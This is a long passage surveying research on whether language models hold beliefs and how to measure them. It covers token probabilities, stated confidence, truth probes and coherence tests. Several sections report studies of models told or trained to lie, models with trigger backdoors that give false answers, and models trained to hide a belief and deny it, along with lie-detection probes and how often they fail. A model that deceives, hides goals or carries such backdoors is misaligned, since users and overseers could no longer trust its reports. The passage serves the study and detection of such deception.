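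They studied 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. In the first experiment, they computed the difference between the log-probabilities that each model gave the two sentences in a grammatical minimal pair. They also asked each model questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" and measured how strongly it preferred one reply over the other, averaged over both orders.

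A model's replies could match its own probabilities just because all good models agree about grammar. Song and colleagues therefore checked whether the replies matched the model's own probabilities better than those of a very similar model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random starting point. Suppose the replies have a correlation of 0.20 with the model's own probabilities, 0.10 with those of an unrelated model, and 0.20 with those of the very similar model. The replies then reflect only what the two similar models have in common, rather than self-knowledge.

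In the actual results, a model's replies matched the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, but after controlling for similarity, they predicted the model's own probabilities no better than another model's. Even the correlation between a model's replies and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. The models answered most of the grammar questions correctly, so they had understood the questions.

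In a second experiment, the researchers asked models which of two words better continued a text. The texts were Wikipedia passages, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words. Again the researchers found no special access, even among the largest models.

Models may be able to learn some self-prediction. In an earlier study, models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models fine-tuned on the same facts, but Song and colleagues point out that the study didn't control for how similar the models were. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that a model is better at modelling itself than other models are at modelling it, but doesn't treat this as demonstrating explicit awareness of its own processing. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

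Part of the difficulty is that a model can often infer its own internal state from the text. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined a study that gave models prompts contradicting a fact they knew, for instance by naming Rome as the capital of France. The models had to predict which of the two competing answers was stronger in their own hidden states. Llama 3 70B was right 46% or 54% of the time, depending on the measure. A simple probe that used only the input embeddings of "France" and "Rome" was right 50% and 55% of the time, so the task didn't require access to the model's later layers.

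Singh and colleagues argue that a real test of introspection must rule out such shortcuts and show that the model represents something about its own state, rather than just responding to it. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state is unusually large would often be right, but it wouldn't be monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

The experiments on verbal confidence partly answer this question. Swapping hidden states changed Gemma's rating while the question and answer stayed the same, so the rating depends on an internal evaluation. But Gemma received its answer as part of a prompt and may have rated it as it would rate anyone's answer. The study didn't compare Gemma's ratings with another model's ratings of the same questions and answers. If the two sets matched, Gemma's ratings would contain no special information about Gemma.

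## What do the measures show when a model states a falsehood on purpose or by training?

If a system prompt tells a model to give wrong answers and a user asks for the capital of Australia, the model may write "Sydney". "Sydney" should then score higher on a measure of how likely the model is to give an answer, while "Canberra" should still score higher on a measure of what the model takes to be true. Without that prompt, "Canberra" would score higher on both, so deliberate falsehoods are a good way to tell which of the two a score measures. Training can also make a model state falsehoods, but it may also change what the model takes to be true.

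### Telling a model to answer falsely

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma et al., 2026) tested Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash with five system prompts. A neutral prompt asked for an answer, and a second asked for a correct answer in a persuasive style. The other three asked for a factually incorrect answer that was stated plainly, made to look honest, or presented with maximum certainty. After reasoning and answering, the model rated on ten-step scales how likely its answer was to be correct (*belief*) and how firmly it could defend the answer if challenged (*commitment*). The study also recorded the probability of every token and the entropy of every prediction.

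The table compares the neutral prompt with the plain falsehood prompt on 100 scenarios with two options each. One scenario is about whether a doctor should choose between patients by medical urgency or by their value to society.

| Measure | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B | GLM-4.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability, whole response | 0.631 → 0.670 | 0.736 → 0.689 | 0.672 → 0.656 |
| Mean entropy, whole response (nats) | 1.11 → 0.98 | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.82 → 0.86 |
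| Mean token probability, final answer | 0.973 → 0.853 | 0.975 → 0.967 | 0.942 → 0.946 |
| Change in reported belief | −0.81 | −0.84 | −0.72 |

Qwen's responses became more predictable when it was told to answer falsely, while GPT-OSS's and GLM's became less predictable. On two other test sets, GPT-OSS's token probabilities fell again, while Qwen's and GLM's mostly changed little. Instructed falsehoods therefore did not shift token probability or entropy in the same way across the three models. This is unsurprising, because each measure is an average over hundreds or thousands of tokens, most of them reasoning.

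The final answer is more informative. GPT-OSS and GLM assigned almost the same probability to the tokens of their false answers as to those of their honest ones, although their reported belief fell sharply. The researchers could locate GLM's final answer in only 58% to 73% of these responses. The answer tokens again mostly repeat the conclusion of the reasoning.

A model told to give an incorrect answer may report low belief in it only because of that instruction. To test this, Asad and colleagues showed each model its deceptive answers again with the original question but without the instruction. On the two-option scenarios, Qwen and GPT-OSS still reported a belief of about 0.05 in those answers. Qwen's P(True), the probability it gives "True" when asked whether an answer is correct, was between 0.003 and 0.019. So a token probability can track the answer a model would otherwise give, if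 the prompt asks about truth. But GLM's P(True) was 0.57 to 0.61 for its false answers, although it rated the same answers at only 0.17 to 0.25 in words. The scenarios are also an odd test of factual belief. Most ask what someone should do, so a model may label an option "incorrect" because it is unethical.

Some responses were deceptive even though the prompt didn't request a falsehood, for example when the model's task was to sell a counterfeit luxury item. Another language model classified responses as deceptive or not from their reasoning and answers. Low token probability identified the deceptive responses with an AUROC of 0.52 to 0.75, depending on the model and test set, compared with 0.60 to 0.88 for low reported belief. Reported belief was the better measure for Qwen and GLM. Token probability was better for GPT-OSS, but only one comparison was available, with just 33 deceptive responses.

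### Falsehoods set off by a trigger

Asad and colleagues also tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-no questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's first name. One version of Qwen2.5-72B answered 97% of questions correctly without the name and 6% with it. Its false answers had a mean token probability of 0.896 and a reported belief of 0.87, compared with 0.890 and 0.89 for its correct answers, so neither measure distinguished false answers from correct ones. In the other five combinations of model and trigger, false answers had lower token probabilities than correct ones, and token probability separated the two with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.98.

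The researchers say that models with high reported belief behave as though they believe the false answers. But the same Qwen model answers correctly when the trigger name is absent, and the name was still in the prompt when the model rated its answer, so it may have changed the rating as well as the answer. Asking for the rating again without the name would help to show whether the high rating depends on it.

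### Probes for deception

Hidden states might reveal more than the output does. *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2025) trained probes on pairs of prompts that asked for honesty or deception. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that the original study caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1%. Its replication found that the released code set the alarm threshold from individual token scores, although the method called for one average score per response. With the threshold set as described, the probe caught 73.2%.

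Cooney and colleagues then compared two ways of making models lie. In the first, they used system prompts to instruct models to give false answers to trivia questions that the models answered correctly under a neutral prompt. In the second, they trained models to hide something. One model treated every user as female. It used feminine forms when it translated a user's sentence into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked.

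They tested a probe like the one in the original study and another that reads the model's reply to "did you lie?". A third detector uses only log-probabilities. After the suspected lie, they ask the model 50 unrelated yes-no questions, and the detector checks the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for a pattern that suggests lying. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed, so 0.5 is chance.

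| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the statement | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Log-probabilities of unrelated answers | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe still ranked many trained lies above honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary chats barely separated the two. The researchers also used a system prompt to give untrained models the hidden-gender behaviour. The first and third detectors stayed near chance, so this type of lie was hard for them to detect even without training. But the "did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which suggests its later failure came from the training.

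Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. They acknowledge that nobody trained the models in their tests to evade the detectors, and that the trained liars came from only two closely related base models. They also note that labeling lies is circular, because researchers must first show that the model believes the opposite of what it said, which already requires some way of detecting lies. As evidence of belief, they relied mainly on the models' written reasoning, which may not reflect the computation behind an answer.

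In the more recent *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) report much better results on hidden goals. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, half of which contained a deliberate falsehood, usually one that contradicted something earlier in the conversation. Their most flexible probe combines information from several layers and many tokens. In one test, two models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the written reasoning removed, the probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the lies with a 3% false alarm rate, which a reader couldn't do from the text alone. The lying model had also been trained on that goal, so the probe might partly detect familiarity with the goal. That seems less likely to be the whole explanation, because the probe learned from other kinds of falsehoods.

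A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most falsehoods when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe that detected falsification by Gemini agents with an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a threshold set for 2% false alarms, but only 18.9% at 1%. Suppose 100 of 100,000 responses are deliberately false. A detector that catches 18.9% of falsehoods with 1% false alarms would catch about 19 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 2% of its alarms would be correct. The probe also used the hidden states of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed transcripts of Gemini's work, so it must have relied on information in the transcripts and can't have been measuring Gemini's beliefs.

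Probe performance often falls further on unfamiliar kinds of deception. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), five probes had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.72 on such data and caught at most 7.5% of deceptive cases at a 1% false alarm rate. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) found that one probe had AUROCs of 0.87, 0.71 and 0.61 in three new settings. Probes trained on examples from those settings reached 0.94, 0.95 and 0.87, so the hidden states contained the information needed to detect deception, but the original probe had learned a direction that didn't transfer well.

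A probe can also detect a judgement that the model makes only when asked. Asad and colleagues trained probes on hidden states from Qwen and GPT-OSS while the models judged whether finished responses were deceptive. These probes had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96. The best ones reached only 0.66 to 0.69 on hidden states from when the models wrote the responses, which was no better than many random directions. The experiment therefore provided no evidence that the models represented deception while writing, although they could recognise it afterwards.

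### Implanting a false fact

Developers can also train a model on documents that present a falsehood as true, without telling it to lie. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they generated 40,000 supporting documents, such as articles and textbook passages, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F.

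Such training raises the probability of "450" in text about baking cakes, because that lowers the loss. The probability would rise whether the model had come to believe the claim or had only learned to repeat it. High token confidence therefore shows that a model is likely to produce an output, which can result from a role, an instruction or training. Slocum and colleagues used three other tests to measure how deeply a model believes an implanted fact.

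The first was *generality*, or whether the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. The cake model's tasks included writing software for a smart oven, describing safety rules for commercial bakeries and estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Models trained on documents generally applied the implanted facts, and so did models without this training whose system prompt argued for the false fact. A third method, which edits selected parameters directly, mostly failed.

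The second test was *robustness*. The researchers told the models that their training had included something false, asked them to find errors in text that supported the false claim, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the document-trained ones usually kept it. Longer reasoning made little difference to a document-trained Qwen3-32B, which noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

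Blatant falsehoods were less stable. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A single question would have been misleading about what this model takes to be true.

The third test compared hidden states using a truth probe trained on ordinary facts. The probe usually classified the implanted claim as true and the original fact as false, whether the claim was implanted by training on documents or by prompting. But prompted models often dropped the claim under pressure, so this kind of probe can reflect what the prompt asserts rather than a settled view.

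Slocum and colleagues then ran a stricter test. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts that needed no implanting. They trained probes to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 topics and tested each on the topic left out. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all of the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended. They also missed three of the five plausible false claims about earlier events, such as a golfer turning down a move to a rival league.

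Even if a probe can separate an implanted claim from genuine knowledge, the model may still believe the claim. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the researchers suspect that the probe relied on this difference. They also implanted true facts, which ruled out the possibility that the probe was simply detecting synthetic training, but it could still have been detecting how surprising the documents made a claim sound.

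## Does a model have degrees of belief, and would these measures reveal them?

Anyone who says that a model lied, or that it is 80% sure of something, assumes that the model has beliefs. Keeling and Street examine this assumption for degrees of belief, or credences. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models mean it literally, and that models plausibly have credences, though nobody has shown that they do. They also argue that the usual techniques may fail to measure credences even if models have them.

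### What a model's credence would be

Keeling and Street consider two ways to read "the model is 80% confident" as shorthand, which would avoid the problem, but neither fits everything researchers say. It could mean a next-token probability, but researchers also describe models as confident in propositions that aren't about tokens, such as that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. It could also mean that someone can extract a well-calibrated number from the model. But many researchers say they want honest models that report their own confidence, and they warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if the model might have confidence of its own.

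Whether a model has degrees of belief, or credences, depends partly on what a credence is. Many economists treat credences as a summary of someone's choices. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, economists can describe the person as maximising expected utility with a particular set of credences, whatever happens in the person's head. Keeling and Street think that researchers who evaluate models use the term in a stronger sense, to mean a state inside the model that helps cause its behaviour.

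The most promising argument that a model has degrees of belief is that they best explain some ability, such as navigating an environment that exists only as text. Keeling and Street answer that the model might instead do this using statistical patterns in language. Truth probes add some support, but a probe would also work if the model had desires that happened to correlate with the truth. Even if a probe does find a state that separates true statements from false ones, that state may not come in degrees.

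### The case against each technique

A model samples its stated confidence like any other text, so the number can vary between runs even though the model hasn't changed. A single stated number therefore can't simply be the model's degree of belief.

Counting answers over many runs averages out this randomness, but the count depends on settings that the user chooses. These include the temperature and the *p* in *top-p sampling*, which keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. In the example with three directors' names, "David" has a probability of 0.66, so about 66 answers in 100 will begin with "David" if *p* is 1, but all 100 will if *p* is 0.6. Keeling and Street suggest setting both the temperature and *p* to 1, which leaves the trained probabilities unchanged. They still see no established reason why the share of answers should match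 a credence.

A language model assigns probabilities to strings, while credences are degrees of belief in propositions, so a researcher needs a rule for getting from one to the other. Keeling and Street consider three rules and reject them all. The first uses the probability of "Yes" after a question such as "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?", but this leaves out other affirmative answers such as "yes" and "absolutely". The second adds up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens, but the totals for yes and no then sum to less than 1, because some probability goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". The third divides each total by the combined total for yes and no, so that the two sum to 1.

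### Strength of belief as assent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend the third rule. They give the model the question "Is it the case that *p*?" and add up the probabilities of all replies that affirm *p*, which gives $as(p)$, and of all replies that deny it, which gives $ds(p)$. The credence is

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If affirmations have a total probability of 0.56 and denials 0.24, the credence is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.24) = 0.70. The underlying link between assent and belief is called the *Minimal Assent Connection*.

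The two sides disagree about the remaining 0.20, some of which may belong to replies such as "probably" or "unsure". Keeling and Street argue that these replies express attitudes to the proposition just as "yes" does, so a rule can't count one and ignore the other. They also see no obvious way to combine, say, a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Hofweber and colleagues deliberately leave out hedged replies because they want to test whether a model's hedges match its credence, and including hedges in the definition would settle part of that question in advance.

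That is a fair reason, but the formula then ignores how much probability the model gives to answers such as "I'm not sure". Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.02, "no" 0.01 and "I'm not sure" 0.97. The formula gives a credence of 0.67, the same as for a model that gives "yes" 0.66 and "no" 0.33. The formula also has other problems that Keeling and Street raise, because the probabilities change with the wording of the question and with the temperature.

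Hofweber and colleagues apply the formula to any model, but they don't think every model has beliefs for it to measure. In their view, a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. Someone who falsely believes she is a head chef has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not. A base model's internal states help it predict text, and a false but simple picture of the world would do this better than a true one if it led to better predictions. Training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for these states, and a camera or training text that developers select for its truth might do the same. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what they think is true, which may be too weak a connection to the truth.

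Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that one cannot infer how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some areas as a by-product. By their account, a base model could have beliefs if some internal state tracked truth and guided its output.

Another objection is that developers can train what a model assents to independently of what it believes. Suppose a company trains its model to answer "no" whenever anyone asks whether its software has a security flaw. The formula then gives a credence near zero that the flaw exists. But if the same model finds the flaw when asked to review the code, and writes a correct patch, it is hard to argue that it considers the flaw so unlikely. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their formula, which measures what they call revealed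 belief, won't work for models that have learned to lie. They doubt that anyone can yet make sense of a model's beliefs apart from the text it produces.

### When a claim and its negation add up to more than one

Credences should obey the rules of probability, so the credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1. In an invented example where they don't, the claim is that the first people in the Americas lived mainly on fish.

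| Question | Affirm | Deny | Other replies | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the case that they did? | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Is it the case that they did not? | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

The credences add up to 1.30. If the model treated them as fair prices, it would pay 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if the claim is true and 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if it is false. It would spend 1.30 and get back 1 whether the claim is true or false. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a *Dutch book*. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) searches for Dutch books in models' probabilities, including ones that arise when a model assigns different probabilities to two descriptions of the same event.

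A language model has no money to lose, so Hofweber and colleagues rely on an argument about accuracy instead. They measure accuracy with the Brier score, added up over the propositions. The philosopher James Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a better score in every possible world. For example, if a model has credences of 0.70 in a claim and 0.60 in its negation, lowering both by 0.15 to 0.55 and 0.45 improves the score whether the claim is true or false.

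| | Penalty if the claim is true | Penalty if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Credences 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.450 | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.650 |
| Credences 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

The coherent pair is better by 0.045 either way, so a model that aims at truth has a reason to be coherent even if nobody bets against it. Hofweber and colleagues think this reason applies to models trained for truthfulness. They expect that both credences could exceed 0.5 in a base model, because it is trained to predict text that contradicts itself.

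### How coherent are the probabilities?

Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested this on uncertain claims. They had GPT-4o write 517 claims, each with its negation, a more specific version and a more general one, and corrected the results by hand. They tested most models on 400 claims and GPT-4o on 100. In one method, they asked the model for a probability five times and averaged its answers. In another, they averaged the five most likely number tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

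| Model and method | Claim and negation miss 100% by over 10 points | Specific version rated lower | General version rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, stated | 94.2% | 59.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, stated | 52.9% | 62.7% | 77.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, token average | 54.9% | 71.2% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4o, stated | 59.0% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o, token average | 58.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% |

The first column is the clearest evidence of incoherence. Even the best of these models missed by more than 10 points on over half the claims, and using token probabilities didn't help. The other two columns probably overstate the problem, because Freedman and Toni counted ties as errors and models tend to state a few round numbers. The token average produces fewer ties, which may be why it did better in those columns.

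Incoherent statements don't prove that the underlying estimates are incoherent. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two LLaMA 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as a cold day and a rainy day in England. They asked about each event and each combination separately, then combined the answers into sums that should equal zero, for example

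$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

The sums deviated from zero in the same pattern as people's answers do. Sums with equal numbers of plus and minus signs came out near zero, and the deviation grew with each extra plus sign. Models with more parameters deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

Zhu and Griffiths explain the pattern with a theory of human judgement, the *Bayesian Sampler*. A person mentally draws $N$ samples from a coherent probability $\theta$ and combines them with a prior of strength $\beta$, which pulls every answer towards one half. The average answer is

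$$\frac{N}{N+2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

Suppose $N$ is 10, $\beta$ is 1, and the three probabilities in the sum are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.80, which are coherent. The average answers are then 0.583, 0.25 and 0.75, and the sum is 0.083 instead of zero, so the incoherence comes only from the reporting. But this theory can't explain the errors in Freedman and Toni's first column. Pulling a claim and its negation equally towards one half leaves their average sum at exactly 1, so any errors beyond random variation must have another cause.

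Another requirement is that credences change correctly in response to evidence. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, tested base models on this. In one example, the model gives a probability to "Jane Austen" and to "William Shakespeare" after "My favourite author is". The researchers then put "I prefer reading social observers" before that sentence and measure how the odds change. Bayes' theorem states what the change should be for two options $c_1$ and $c_2$ and evidence $x$:

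$$\log\frac{P(c_1 \mid x)}{P(c_2 \mid x)} - \log\frac{P(c_1)}{P(c_2)} = \log\frac{P(x \mid c_1)}{P(x \mid c_2)}$$

They get the right-hand side by naming each author in the prompt and reading the probability the model then gives the evidence. The *Bayesian Coherence Coefficient* is the correlation between the two sides over 6,460 cases. It rose from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 15 billion parameters. The two sides had the same sign in 64% to 76% of cases, depending on the model.

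A correlation doesn't measure the size of the updates, which were too small in every model. In the Qwen model, the observed change in log-odds was about 0.48 times the expected change, so evidence that should have tripled the odds multiplied them by only about 1.7. Imran and colleagues chose a correlation because a measure of error would reward ignorance. If a model gave every token the same probability, its observed and expected changes would both be zero, and so would its error.

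They acknowledge that token probabilities may not be the credences that guide a model's actions. In the example above, the probabilities are about what an imaginary speaker will write next. A good enough text predictor should update these probabilities roughly as Bayes' theorem requires, whether or not it believes anything. The study also covers only base models, which Hofweber and colleagues say have no beliefs.

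Stronger tests still find incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked for forecasts about events built from stock returns and computed the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against them. They found substantial incoherence, which grew when the events had richer logical connections. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) also finds little exact coherence, but reports that the probabilities usually need only modest adjustments to become coherent.

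### How much incoherence can a believer have?

People's probability judgements are also incoherent, but we don't conclude that people have no beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, therefore set a weaker requirement than coherence, testing whether a single number per case can predict a model's answers to many different questions about that case.

They used 500 cases from each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in a game of Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will have the higher result. For each case, the model gave one numerical probability, answered two multiple-choice questions about likelihood and made 13 yes-or-no decisions. The researchers assumed that a hidden degree of belief $z$ lies behind all 16 responses. For decision $j$, the chance of a "yes" is

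$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{yes}) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit} z$$

where logit is the logarithm of the odds. They estimated $z$ from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. The stated probability alone recovered over 90% of this predictive power in the best models, so it was a good measure of whatever $z$ is.

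They also presented the same decision in three ways. The prompt either stated a 33% probability threshold for acting, made a missed case twice as bad as a false alarm, or offered a bet that pays 2 to 1. In all three versions, a model should act when the probability is above 33%. Weaker models used different thresholds across the versions and often needed a higher probability to bet, while the strongest model mostly used the same threshold.

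Smolin and Wilder note that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that models have beliefs. A medical formula that computes a risk score and compares it with a threshold would fit their equation perfectly. Their result supports attributing credences to models in the economists' sense, but it does not show whether a state inside the model plays the role that Keeling and Street have in mind.

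### Four criteria for an internal belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for judging whether a model's internal state counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. Token probabilities and stated confidence are outputs, so at best they are evidence of such a state, while a probe is meant to read it directly.

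*Accuracy* means the state is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Otherwise, the state couldn't help explain the model's success. Someone interpreting an unknown language likewise starts by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it is raining. All three measures can do well on familiar questions, though post-training often makes token probabilities overconfident, and stated confidence is often too high. But as with truth probes, an accuracy test can't easily distinguish what is true from what people commonly accept.

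*Coherence* includes following the rules of probability, giving the same answer to paraphrases, and answering sensibly about compound sentences. The tests above show that stated and token probabilities are only roughly coherent, and early truth probes failed on sentences containing "not". *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extends the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to stated beliefs and probe outputs. Contrast-consistent search showed that coherence alone can't identify belief.

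*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading the state works across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include it for a practical reason: a researcher who had to look in a different place for each topic couldn't read beliefs about a new one. Asking for a number and applying the yes-no formula both work the same way on every subject, though the results may be less reliable on some. Probes are less uniform. Marks and Tegmark found different truth directions even for plain and negated statements about cities, and other probes lost much of their accuracy on new tasks.

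*Use* means that the model relies on an internal representation to produce its output, as a person relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. A researcher shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was using the representation as a belief.

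Token probabilities trivially meet this criterion, because the software picks tokens from them. That doesn't show that they affect the model's other decisions, although confidence measured in advance modestly predicts when a model declines to answer. A stated confidence could reflect a state that the model uses, and the swapping experiments on Gemma suggest that such a state underlies its ratings. Adding a truth probe's direction changes how a model labels statements as true or false, but this is a narrow use. The umbrella test would be more convincing, because its question doesn't mention truth.

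### One model, many authors

These criteria assume there is one set of beliefs to find, but a base model has learned to continue text written by millions of people who disagree with one another. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) therefore distinguishes the *simulator*, which is the model together with the sampling process, from the characters it produces. A character can appear to have beliefs, but the simulator has none, and "there is no such thing as the true authentic voice" of the base model. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) adds that a conversation rarely fixes a single character, so the model in effect simulates every character that fits the text so far.

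On this view, the probability of "yes" is an average over possible authors $a$:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sum_a P(a \mid x)\,P(\text{yes} \mid x, a)$$

Suppose half the possible authors would affirm a claim with a probability of 0.9 and the other half with a probability of 0.1. The average is 0.5, although no author is undecided. If the model happens to write "yes", the author is now 90% likely to be from the first group, and the probability of affirming the claim again rises to 0.82 without any new evidence about the world.

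Averaging over coherent authors can also produce incoherent probabilities. Suppose 70% of the possible authors are believers given the wording of the claim, but 60% are doubters given the wording of its negation. The claim gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 and the negation gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. These add up to 1.24, even though each author's own probabilities add up to 1.

One reply is that the characters might all draw on one underlying record of what is true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five generic period characters. They collected false claims that each character would have believed, and used a truth probe to see whether playing the character made the model represent those claims as true. They scaled the probe's scores so that false statements average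 0 and true ones average 1.

Prompting Llama 3.3 70B to play the characters changed what it said but had little effect on how it represented truth. Fine-tuning it on 300 in-character answers raised the scores of the false claims by only 0.05, and the model defended those claims against a challenge 14% of the time. More thorough character training raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended the claims 62% of the time. Training that makes a model broadly malicious produced the largest change, 0.28, on false claims about historical atrocities.

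This is evidence that a model can play a role without changing its representation of the facts, and that some training does change that representation. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may track something other than belief. A probe that tracked whether people today accept a claim would also give the same readings while a model played Darwin. The study also used models already trained as assistants, whereas the objection applies most directly to base models. Hofweber and colleagues can accept the objection for base models and still hold that training for truthfulness creates beliefs.

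Another reply attributes beliefs to a model in a particular conversation instead of to the network as a whole. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about 30 cases in each area, with five separate runs per case, and asked for a probability five times after each run. About half the variation in a model's answers to a given case depended on which reasoning it had written. The runs still had much in common, since responses from one run helped to predict decisions in another, but responses from the same run were generally better predictors.

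If beliefs belong partly to the conversation, a researcher can change them by measuring them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes how this complicates experiments that try to find out what a model believes by varying the situation and watching how it responds. The model may take the description of a new situation as an instruction to play a part, which is difficult to tell apart from a real change of belief.
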